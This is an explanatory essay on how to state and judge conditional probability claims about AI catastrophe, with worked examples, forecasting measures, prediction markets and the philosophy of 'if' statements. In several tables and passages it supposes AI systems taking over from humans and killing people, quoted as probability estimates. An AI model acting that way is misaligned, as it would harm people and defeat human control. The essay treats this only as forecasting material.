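# How to State and Evaluate Conditional Probability Claims in AI Risk Arguments

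## What a conditional claim about AI catastrophe says

People who work on AI safety use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence leads to a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The programmer Tim Tyler had used the term in comments on the forum LessWrong by 2009. It spread in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public. People now ask for one another's p(doom) in interviews and at parties, and the answer is often a single percentage. Some people mean the overall probability of a catastrophe, while others mean the probability if some earlier event happens, such as the arrival of a much more capable AI.

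Two people can give different numbers for p(doom) and still hold the same view, if only one of the numbers is conditional. Suppose Ruth says 20% and Omar says 40%. Ruth means the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040, across all the ways the years until then might go. Omar means the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 if someone builds superintelligence, that is, AI far better than the best people at nearly every kind of thinking. If both think there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence in that time, and both consider the risk from weaker AI negligible, then Ruth's number is half of Omar's because she has included the chance that no one builds it.

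Readers can also miss a real disagreement. If Omar had said 20%, he and Ruth would have seemed to agree, even though his overall estimate would have been 10%, half of hers.

Published figures have the same problem. In October 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a probability of 50%, conditional on someone creating superintelligence. A month earlier, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had given a probability of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. Readers can't tell from the percentages alone whether Irving and Hubinger disagree.

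### What people mean by "doom"

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) listed several meanings of "p(doom)". It can mean the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the probability that, if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives, we die shortly afterward, or the same probability with superintelligence as the condition. King noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it to mean death by AI at any point in the indefinite future. King thought these versions could have wildly different probabilities, and that people who don't specify which one they mean talk past each other.

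Changing the date alone can change p(doom) a lot. One reader of King's post described a person who thinks that current language models will never become AGI, but that AGI will be hard to align (to give the goals its makers intend) once somebody builds it. That person can consistently hold a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030. Another reader pointed out that a bare p(doom) isn't conditioned on anything people do about the risk, so it sounds fixed, when effective regulation might lower it a great deal.

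Claims about AI catastrophe also differ in the outcome they refer to. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* distinguished four outcomes: AI takeover, human extinction, human extinction due to AI takeover, and the loss of all value in the future. The commenter expected their probabilities to be pretty different.

The post recommends giving at least two separate figures: the probability of doom if we build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and the probability of doom all things considered. Its reason is that a single number conflates how hard superintelligence is to handle with how competently humanity will handle it. A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, since the techniques will have changed by then. The first figure could therefore greatly overstate the real risk, and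 listeners would keep mistaking it for a forecast. This seems right as a warning against quoting the first figure alone. It is a weaker reason for not asking the question, since listeners are much less likely to make that mistake when a speaker gives both figures and labels them.

### One person, several numbers

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later became head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, answered several versions of the question in his 2023 essay "My views on 'doom'". *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his figures and their components. "Powerful AI" here means AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

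| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: AI systems that humans build take over. 7%: those systems don't, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows some day |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of an AI takeover. 9%: for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: AI takeover. 9%: the deaths without a takeover. 15%: other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

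The rows overlap because the 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people is included in both of the first two outcomes. Christiano counts it only once in the 46% total. He could fairly have given 20%, 22% or 46% to someone who asked for his "p(doom)".

Christiano told a reader that these are all-things-considered figures, which allow for people's efforts to prevent the worst. In the same discussion, he also gave a conditional figure. If nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he would put the chance that human-built AI takes over at about 50%, compared with the 15% in the table. He had doubts about the 50% because it isn't clear what "no effort" would mean, such as whether a company that makes its product safe in order to sell it is making an effort.

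The reader in that exchange had given a conditional probability of more than 95%, which turned out to also assume that whatever safeguards people try will be insufficient. That extra condition explains some of the gap between 95% and 50%, though probably not all of it. Christiano thought they still had a real disagreement, since he had little idea how hard a takeover would be to prevent and the reader was confident that it would be very hard.

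Christiano asked readers to treat all the figures as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Writers in this field give exact-looking decimals so that people can check the arithmetic, not because anyone knows the probabilities that precisely.

### Credence and conditional probability

These numbers are all credences. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a statement, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), and can also be written as a percentage, so 0.2 is the same as 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who strongly believes they are alive, is fairly confident of staying alive until their next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. Credences don't require a record of past cases, so people can have them about AI catastrophes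 even without a record of past ones.

A person's credences are coherent when they are consistent with the rules of probability. Dorothy Edgington, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), reduces this requirement to the rule that if exactly one of a list of possibilities must be true, the credences in them must add up to 1. Someone who is 30% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 80% confident that it won't breaks this rule. A person with coherent credences can still be badly wrong about the world.

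The conditional probability of Y given X, written P(Y|X), is the probability of Y on the supposition that X. Thomas Bayes needed the idea in the eighteenth century to work out how likely two events are to happen together, and his answer is now called the product rule:

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Edgington's example is a ball picked at random from a collection in which 70% of the balls are red and 60% of the red ones have a black spot. The probability of picking a red ball with a spot is 60% of 70%, or 42%. Dividing both sides of the rule by P(X) turns it into a definition:

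P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) ÷ P(X), provided that P(X) is above zero

With this formula, a reader can calculate conditional probabilities that Christiano's table does not include. He gives 22% to a takeover and 11% to a takeover that kills most humans within ten years. Given a takeover, then, the probability that it kills most humans in that time is 11 ÷ 22, or 50%. Swapping the two statements gives a different probability. He gives 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, so given that they do, the probability that a takeover is the cause is 11 ÷ 20, or 55%. These two results happen to be close, but a conditional probability and its reverse can differ widely. For example, the probability that someone was near water given that they drowned is far higher than the probability that someone drowns given that they are near water.

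### The Ramsey test

People usually reach a conditional credence by supposing X and then asking how confident they are in Y, rather than by dividing one probability by another. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who described it in a 1929 footnote. He wrote that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither knows whether p will happen, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis.

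Your P(Y|X) is how confident you would be in Y if you supposed that X was true and changed your other beliefs only where X gave you a reason to. For example, X might be that AI capabilities keep improving at their recent pace until 2030, and Y that a catastrophe follows by 2040. Supposing X, you would presumably also believe that no treaty had stopped this progress and that chips had remained available.

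Your judgment about what will happen if X occurs doesn't depend on how likely you think X is. People often make such judgments about things they don't expect. In Edgington's example, someone whose partner is about to go away says: I probably won't need to get in touch, but if I do, I'll need a phone number. It would be odd to doubt the claim about the phone number because the need to get in touch is unlikely to arise. Similarly, someone who expects AI progress to stall next year can still have a firm opinion about what would happen if it didn't.

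The test works only for someone who gives X a probability above zero, because calculating P(Y|X) requires dividing by P(X). As Edgington notes, people who know for sure that Ann is in Paris don't go in for thoughts that begin "If Ann is not in Paris". This limit seldom matters here, since few people should be that certain about the future of AI. A more common mistake is to confuse P(Y|X) with the probability of the material conditional, the logician's version of "if X, then Y", which counts as true whenever X is false.

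### A worked example

Let X be "the capability trend continues to 2030" and Y be "an AI catastrophe by 2040". In logicians' terms X is the antecedent and Y the consequent; "condition" and "outcome" are plainer names for them. Imagine a forecaster with these three credences, invented to keep the arithmetic easy:

- P(X) = 0.5. The trend is as likely to continue as not.
- P(Y|X) = 0.3. If it continues, the forecaster is 30% confident of a catastrophe.
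- P(Y|not-X) = 0.04. If it does not continue, a catastrophe could still happen, but the forecaster thinks it unlikely.

There are four kinds of future, depending on whether the condition holds and whether the outcome occurs. The product rule gives the probability of each.

| Kind of future | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trend continues, catastrophe (X and Y) | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
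| Trend continues, no catastrophe (X and not-Y) | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Trend stops, catastrophe (not-X and Y) | 0.5 × 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trend stops, no catastrophe (not-X and not-Y) | 0.5 × 0.96 | 0.48 |

The four probabilities add up to 1, as coherence requires. It may help to picture them as 100 equally likely futures, a device from Edgington's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The trend continues in 50 futures, 15 of which contain a catastrophe, and stops in the other 50, 2 of which contain a catastrophe.

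Running the Ramsey test on this picture means crossing out the 50 futures in which the trend stops. Of the 50 that remain, 15 contain a catastrophe, and 15 ÷ 50 is 0.3, the conditional probability the forecaster started with. The crossed-out futures don't affect this result. The forecaster could raise the number of catastrophes among them from 2 to 20, or lower it to zero, and P(Y|X) would stay at 0.3.

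For the unconditional risk, P(Y), cross out nothing and count every future with a catastrophe in it: 15 + 2 = 17 out of 100. So P(Y) = 0.17. This is the law of total probability, which in symbols is:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) + P(not-X) × P(Y|not-X) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.17

The unconditional risk is therefore an average of the two conditional risks, weighted by how likely the condition is to hold or fail, so it lies between them. In Ruth and Omar's case, the risk was zero if the condition failed, so the unconditional risk was just the probability of the condition multiplied by the risk if it held.

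Suppose the forecaster publishes only this sentence: "If the capability trend continues to 2030, there is a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040." A reader who takes 30% as the forecaster's overall estimate will overstate it by 13 percentage points. A reader who notices the condition still can't calculate the overall estimate of 0.17, because the sentence leaves out two of the three numbers needed, P(X) and P(Y|not-X).

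Many arguments about AI risk have the form of that sentence. Their authors describe a trend, argue that catastrophe follows if it continues, and often stop there. When challenged on how likely a catastrophe is, they may reply that the claim was only conditional. Sometimes that is a fair reply. Someone can coherently be 90% confident of a catastrophe if the trend continues, give the trend a 5% chance of continuing, and put the risk at 1% otherwise. Their unconditional risk is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5%.

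It is less clear how to judge an author who gives the 90% but declines to give an overall figure. An engineer might know a lot about how a very capable system would fail and almost nothing about investment, chip supply or politics, which P(X) depends on. But readers have to decide how worried to be, and the 90% doesn't help them much without an estimate of P(X). The question is whether someone can be confident in "if X, then Y" while thinking Y is unlikely, or while having no estimate of its probability at all.

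## Writing the condition and the outcome so that they can be checked

When an author gives only a conditional probability, readers can't judge it until they know exactly what the condition and the outcome are. The sentence "If AI progress continues, catastrophe follows" defines neither. Two people who accept it today could look at the same records in 2030 and disagree about whether AI progress had continued, and in 2040 they could disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened. The sentence also doesn't give a probability, and "follows" sounds close to certain.

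### Choosing a trend and a threshold

One measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. It combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch found this rate by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, the last of them in June 2026.

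By November 12, 2026, the line had reached 168. Three days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Epoch's November 11 newsletter. That is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it.

Whether the trend "continued" that month depends on the definition. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for a new record model ran from 164.5 to 174.1, and Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of it. If an author had defined "continues" as "stays inside the interval", a score one point higher would have counted as the end of the trend, even though it would have meant faster progress. People who argue that AI is dangerous rarely intend that, so a minimum score usually suits their arguments better than a range.

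Extending the line to January 1, 2030, gives a score of about 212, which could serve as the minimum. Reaching 212 from the new record of 174 would take only about 12 points a year, so someone who means 14 points a year from that record would write 218 instead. If "to 2030" means the end of 2030, both numbers rise by 14.

The rate of progress depends on where the trend line starts. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Someone who wrote "if the trend continues" in early 2024 would have meant much slower progress than someone who writes it now.

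According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and refits the other scores as models and benchmarks are added. Earlier scores can shift by a few points, so the author should name the version of the index or the two fixed points. The author should also specify publicly released models. Anthropic's charts of December 2026 included three unreleased ones, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, and the latest of these scored well above Fable 5.2.

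### Compute growth is a different condition

Some arguments start from compute, the amount of computation available for building and running AI. Compute can keep growing while capabilities level off, for example if larger training runs stop producing much improvement. If researchers find better methods, capabilities can keep growing without ever-larger training runs. The same Chinese report quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that people often overestimate the figure.

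Replacing "if capabilities keep growing" with "if compute keeps growing" changes the probability. In the running example, capability growth continues in 50 of 100 futures, where the risk is 30%, and stops in the other 50, where the risk is 4%. Suppose compute growth continues in 60 futures, and capability growth also continues in 40 of those. If the risk depends only on capabilities, the 60 futures contain 40 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.04 = 12.8 catastrophes. The risk given continued compute growth is 12.8 ÷ 60, or about 21%. An author who argues from capabilities but writes "if compute keeps growing" has attached the 30% to the wrong condition.

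Even "compute" needs a definition, because its growth rate depends on what is measured. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

Another option is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. "If loss keeps falling at the usual rate" could therefore refer to the 2022–2025 rate or the much faster rate since.

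Loss also doesn't reflect part of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

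The best measure is the one closest to the reason the author expects a catastrophe. A high ECI score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a researcher's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If the worry is that AI will take over AI research, it makes more sense to track how much of that research AI does, which is one of the measures proposed in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

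Any of these measures could stop working before 2030. The evaluation group METR has already warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A claim that runs to 2030 should name a substitute measure or a person who will decide.

### Defining the outcome

"Catastrophe" needs a threshold, a date and a test of cause. In the running example, it means that before January 1, 2040, more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and that AI is a main cause. This definition excludes an AI takeover that kills few people, so an author who also worries about that should give it a separate probability.

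The cause is the hardest part to settle. If a war kills a billion people and both sides used AI to choose targets, people could disagree about whether AI was a main cause. One test is whether a panel named in advance judges that the deaths would not have happened without the AI systems. Nobody could apply this test if everyone died, but the definition is still worth writing because readers today need to know what the 30% is a probability of.

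The condition and the outcome shouldn't overlap. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), which describes a way to draw out experts' reasoning, rules out conditions that share measurement criteria with the outcome. The claim "If we lose control of advanced AI, catastrophe follows" comes close to breaking this rule, because someone who already counts losing control as a catastrophe can give it a probability near 100% without having learned anything about the world.

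The dates for the condition and the outcome can also overlap. A catastrophe in 2028 might end AI development, and with it the trend. That future would then count as one in which the condition failed and the outcome occurred. In the running example, the trend stops in 50 futures, 2 of which contain a catastrophe. If one of those catastrophes is what stopped the trend, the risk in the other 49 futures is 1 ÷ 49, or about 2%, compared with 4% across all 50.

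### Adding assumptions about safeguards

The 30% also hides an assumption about what governments and companies do. Let "safeguards" mean that by January 1, 2030, both the United States and China have laws in force that allow a regulator to block the release of a dangerous model. Suppose that, if the capability trend continues, the forecaster gives this a probability of 0.4. Here is what happens in 100 futures in which the trend continues:

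| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With safeguards | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Without safeguards | 60 | 28 | about 47% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Adding "and there are safeguards" to the condition lowers the probability from 30% to 5%, while adding "and there are no safeguards" raises it to about 47%. The three figures are consistent, but quoting only one can make the same forecaster sound relaxed or alarmed.

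Adding detail to the condition can make a catastrophe more likely given that condition. The detail removes some futures from consideration, both with and without catastrophes, and the probability rises if the futures that remain are more dangerous on average than the ones removed. Adding detail to an ordinary prediction, in contrast, can never make it more likely. "The trend continues and there are safeguards" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, less than the 0.5 for the trend alone. Detail in the outcome can't raise the probability either, so "a catastrophe that starts with a cyberattack" can't be more likely than "a catastrophe".

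"Safeguards" here means laws that exist, whether or not they work. The condition "if the trend continues and the safeguards fail" would already include part of the outcome. The reader who gave Christiano a figure above 95% did something close to that.

An author can't list every detail. Molly weighs details by mutual information, which measures how much, on average, finding out whether a detail is true would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. An irrelevant detail scores zero. The safeguards in the table score about 0.17 bits. Suppose the forecaster also thinks an American and a foreign company are equally likely to lead in 2030, and puts the risk at 29% in one case and 31% in the other. The leading company's nationality then scores about 0.0003 bits, so the author can leave it out.

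### Observing a trend and changing it

"If the trend stops" could mean "if we learn that it has stopped" or "if we stop it". The conditional probability P(Y|X), where X is the condition and Y is the outcome, uses the first meaning. Statisticians write the second as P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. The two probabilities can be very different, because whatever brings X about may also affect Y.

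A trend might stop because of a technical barrier that nobody can get past, or because governments ban further progress. The forecaster's 4% is an average over all such futures, so it isn't the risk after a deliberate halt. A halt can also leave behind progress that nobody has used yet. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examined a proposal for AI companies to pause training models with lower loss. They warned that companies could keep discovering better training methods during the pause. If the limit then ended or a company broke it, capabilities could quickly and nearly catch up with the old trend. They still thought the proposal would do more good than harm.

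They also pointed out that companies could game the limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss on ordinary text. A measure good enough for watching a trend may fail once companies have a reason to manipulate it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition for a deliberate slowdown that still works when companies relabel what they do, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way.

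The reason for a halt can distort the comparison even more. Suppose in a separate example that AI turns out to be hard to control in 200 of 1,000 futures. Alarming incidents are common in those 200, and governments order a halt in half of them. Governments order a halt in only one in eight of the other 800. The table shows how many futures of each kind end in catastrophe.

| | Halt | No halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
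| AI is hard to control | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| AI is easier to control | 1 of 100 (1%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| All futures | 21 of 200 (10.5%) | 54 of 800 (about 7%) |

A halt halves the risk in both kinds of future. But in the bottom row, the risk is 10.5% with a halt and about 7% without one, which makes halts look dangerous. This is due to confounding, since halts and catastrophes are both more likely when AI is hard to control and so tend to occur together.

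To find the effect of a halt, keep the mix of futures at 200 and 800 whatever governments do. Assuming that nothing else affects both halts and catastrophes, the risks are:

- P(catastrophe|do(halt)) = 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 4.8%
- P(catastrophe|do(no halt)) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 9.6%

Someone who hears of a halt and only wants to know how worried to be should use the 10.5%. A government deciding whether to order a halt should compare 4.8% with 9.6%.

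### Can conditional prediction markets guide decisions?

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using prediction markets to make decisions like this, a system he calls futarchy. In a conditional prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an outcome happens, and they get their money back if the condition isn't met. If a contract on a catastrophe given a halt traded at 5 cents, and one given no halt at 10 cents, halting would seem to be safer.

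In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that prices in conditional prediction markets estimate P(Y|X), when a decision needs P(Y|do(X)). For example, a market might predict a higher risk of nuclear war if the US president declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Part of the increase could reflect the danger of the no-fly zone itself, and the rest could reflect what the declaration would reveal about the president's mood, and so about what else he might do.

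The problem remains when the market makes the decision. In Dynomight's thought experiment, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and you think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. After a week of trading, someone flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price. Those contracts pay $1 if the coin lands heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

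Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B can be worth more. Suppose you pay 80 cents for a contract on B, and other traders then learn whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, the contract's price rises and you make 20 cents, and if it always lands tails, the price falls and you get your 80 cents back. Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market, and traders priced B far above A until a day before the close, when the truth about B came out.

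Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix this in general. Two traders could agree about everything that happens when the market goes ahead, but disagree about what would have happened in the cases where it cancels. They would expect the same return from any contract, so nobody could tell from its price which of them is right.

Hanson accepts the coin examples but not the conclusion. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set prices and before someone makes the decision. He says he has discussed the problem since 1999. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing the time of the decision just beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, a market can offer "wait" as one of the options at each possible moment.

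Another remedy is to make some decisions at random, since a random choice carries no hidden information. In his Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, though estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. A commenter asked whether the market would also need to be conditional on the decision being random, which seems right if the price is to exclude ordinary rejections.

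Hanson and Dynomight both think that conditional market prices mislead when the decision-maker will know more than the traders did, but they disagree about how easily people can avoid that situation. Hanson's remedies look practical for a company board with a fixed meeting date. They look much less practical for an international halt to AI development, which governments might negotiate for years using secret information and are very unlikely to order by lottery. For claims about AI catastrophe, it is safer to follow Dynomight's recommendation and treat conditional markets like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read skeptically.

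### A checklist and a rewritten sentence

Before publishing a conditional claim, an author can check these points:

- Does the condition name a measure, a threshold and a date?
- Does faster progress than expected still count as the trend continuing?
- Who decides if the measure changes or disappears?
- Does the outcome have a threshold, a deadline and a test of cause?
- Could the same event count toward both the condition and the outcome?
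- Which laws and safeguards does the figure assume, or is it an average over several possibilities?
- Is the claim about learning that the condition holds, or about making it hold?

The original sentence was:

> If AI progress continues, catastrophe follows.

With the invented numbers of the running example, it becomes:

> If the best publicly released AI model scores at least 212 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on January 1, 2030, there is a 30% chance that more than 10% of the people alive will die within a five-year period before January 1, 2040, with AI as a main cause. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A panel named in advance will settle any dispute about the score or the cause. The 30% is an average of a 5% chance if the United States and China both have laws by 2030 that allow a regulator to block dangerous models, and a chance of about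 47% otherwise. These are forecasts for someone who learns that the condition holds, and they don't estimate the effect of speeding up AI, halting it or passing such laws.

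## Telling a conditional probability from the probability that an "if" statement is true

When a forecaster says "If the capability trend continues to 2030, there is a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040", the 30% is the probability of a catastrophe on the supposition that the trend continues. Because it seems to be the probability that the statement "if the trend continues, there will be a catastrophe" is true, readers may deny that statement, join it to other claims with "and", or multiply its probability by something else, all of which can lead to mistakes. In the 1960s, philosophers began looking for a statement whose probability of being true always equals the corresponding conditional probability. In 1976, David Lewis proved that, on natural assumptions, no such statement exists.

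### The material conditional

The obvious candidate for the meaning of an "if" statement is the material conditional, which Gottlob Frege used in his logic of 1879 and which logic textbooks still teach. On this reading, "if X, then Y" is false when X is true and Y is false, and true in every other case, so it means the same as "either not X, or Y".

In the running example, X is "the capability trend continues to 2030" and Y is "an AI catastrophe by 2040". The trend stops in 50 of 100 equally likely futures, and the material conditional "if X, then Y" is true in all 50, whether or not they contain a catastrophe. It is also true in the 15 futures in which the trend continues and a catastrophe follows, so its probability is 65 out of 100, or 0.65. The conditional probability of Y given X counts only the 50 futures in which the trend continues, so it is 15 out of 50, or 0.30.

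The general formula is:

P(not-X or Y) = P(not-X) + P(X) × P(Y|X)

The material conditional therefore gets more probable as the condition gets less probable. Suppose the forecaster hears news that makes the trend less likely to continue but has no bearing on what would happen if it did. P(Y|X) stays at 0.30, and the other figures change like this:

| Probability that the trend continues | "If it continues, catastrophe" (material) | "If it continues, no catastrophe" (material) | Probability of catastrophe given that it continues |
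| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.825 | 0.925 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

In the bottom row, both material conditionals are nearly certain, even though they make opposite predictions. Their probabilities are that high only because the trend stops in 90 of the 100 futures. Using the material reading, one person could call the argument for catastrophe 93% likely to be correct, while another could give the argument against it an even higher probability.

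Edgington's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes people planning a drive. They think there is a 50% chance of snow and a 20% chance that the road will be impassable if it snows. On the material reading, "if it snows, the road will be impassable" has a probability of 0.6. If the chance of snow drops to 25%, the statement's probability rises to 0.8, even though nobody has learned anything about the road.

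The material reading has defenders because it works well for certainties. If all you know about two balls in a bag is that at least one is red, you can conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is, just as the material reading allows. Conditional probability gives the same answer, since it is 1 whenever you have ruled out "X and not Y" but not X. The two differ only when people are less than certain, as they always are about AI catastrophes.

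*In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that the material reading seems absurd only because people misunderstand lawlike "if" sentences, which mean roughly "B whenever A". This may be right for a sentence such as "if a shape is a square, it has four sides", which covers many cases and has no exceptions. The argument helps much less with a forecast about one trend in one decade, to which the forecaster gives only 30%.

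### Adams's thesis and Stalnaker's thesis

Even if the material conditional gives the wrong number, some other statement might give the right one. Two proposals from the 1960s and 1970s are easy to confuse, partly because writers use the proposals' names in different ways.

According to Ernest Adams's thesis, how assertable "if X, then Y" is depends on P(Y|X), much as the assertability of an ordinary statement depends on how likely it is to be true. The thesis doesn't require the conditional to be true or false at all.

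Robert Stalnaker's thesis is that the probability that "if X, then Y" is true equals P(Y|X), whenever P(Y|X) is defined. *Sequence and Consequence* (Dorr and Mandelkern, 2024) gives an example that makes the thesis hard to reject. If David is about to roll a fair die, how likely is it that if he rolls an even number, he'll roll a two? The natural answer is 1/3, which is the conditional probability. On the material reading, the answer would be 2/3, because the "if" statement would also be true whenever he rolled an odd number.

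Stalnaker also proposed that "if X, then Y" is true if Y is true in the possible world where X is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. When X is actually true, that world is the actual world, so the proposal makes a difference only when X is false.

In the running example, the trend stops in 50 futures. The conditional is true in one of these futures if there would have been a catastrophe in the most similar future in which the trend continued. The conditional is also true in 15 of the other futures, so for its probability to be 0.30, it must be true in exactly 15 of these 50. It would then be just as likely to be true when the trend stops as when it continues, and similarity gives us no reason to expect this.

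An example with drinking straws, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how far the probability that a conditional is true can be from the conditional probability. Of 100 straws, 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. You pick one without seeing its length. How likely is it that if your straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm? Only one of the ten straws over 10 cm is under 15 cm, so the answer should be 10%. But if you picked a 10 cm straw, the most similar case in which your straw is longer is presumably the one in which it is 11 cm. On Stalnaker's account, the conditional is then true for the 90 shortest straws as well as the 11 cm one, so the probability that it is true is 91%.

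The problem appears even with four equally likely possibilities, one for each combination of X and Y being true or false. The probability of Y given X is 0.5. But *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) points out that Stalnaker's conditional "if X, then Y" has a probability of 0.75 if the X-world closest to the worlds where X is false is one where Y is true, and 0.25 if it is one where Y is false.

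### How people judge "if" sentences

Experiments suggest that few people use the material reading when they estimate probabilities. In 2003, Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over told people how many cards of each kind were in a pack, then asked how likely a sentence like "if the card is yellow, it has a circle on it" was to be true of a card drawn at random. Many gave the conditional probability. Another common answer was the probability that both parts were true, which would be 0.15 in the running example.

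Later studies tested whether it matters if the condition is relevant to the outcome. For our forecaster, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is 0.17 whether or not it rains in Oslo on Tuesday, but "If it rains in Oslo on Tuesday, there will be an AI catastrophe by 2040" is still an odd thing to say. Psychologists measure relevance by subtracting P(Y|not-X) from P(Y|X). A positive result means that the condition makes the outcome more likely. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, report that the evidence that people's probabilities for "if" statements match the conditional probabilities is good when the condition is relevant, and more complicated otherwise.

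Researchers still disagree about what causes this relevance effect. *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect* attributes it to how well the two parts of the sentence cohere, not to what "if" means. In 2025, Zhan and Wang suggested that it might be an artifact of cases with probabilities of exactly zero or one. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) replied that Zhan and Wang's statistical model was invalid. They added that the original experiments had used sentences tested beforehand for whether people saw the condition as a reason for the outcome, a reason against it, or neither.

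An experiment in *Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance* found that conditional probability predicted which conditionals people called true, and that relevance added no predictive power beyond that. But Sikorski (2022) argues in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals* that the available evidence does not give much support to either Adams's thesis or the claim that the probability that a conditional is true equals the conditional probability.

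For claims about AI catastrophe, the dispute over relevance probably matters little, because anyone who makes such a claim thinks the condition matters. In the running example, the difference is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. The people who answered with the probability that both parts are true are a bigger concern for a writer. Such a reader might take "a 30% chance of catastrophe if the trend continues" to mean a 30% chance that the trend continues and a catastrophe follows, which is twice the probability the forecaster gives to both happening. "Of the futures in which the trend continues, 30% contain a catastrophe" is harder to misread.

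Some examples tempt even careful people to give a different number. In one from Boylan and Mandelkern's *Triviality and Tenability*, David flips a fair coin to choose between two urns of ten marbles each. The first has eight red marbles and two black ones, all with a white spot. The second has two red marbles and eight black ones, none with a spot. He then picks a marble at random from the chosen urn. If it's red, will it have a spot?

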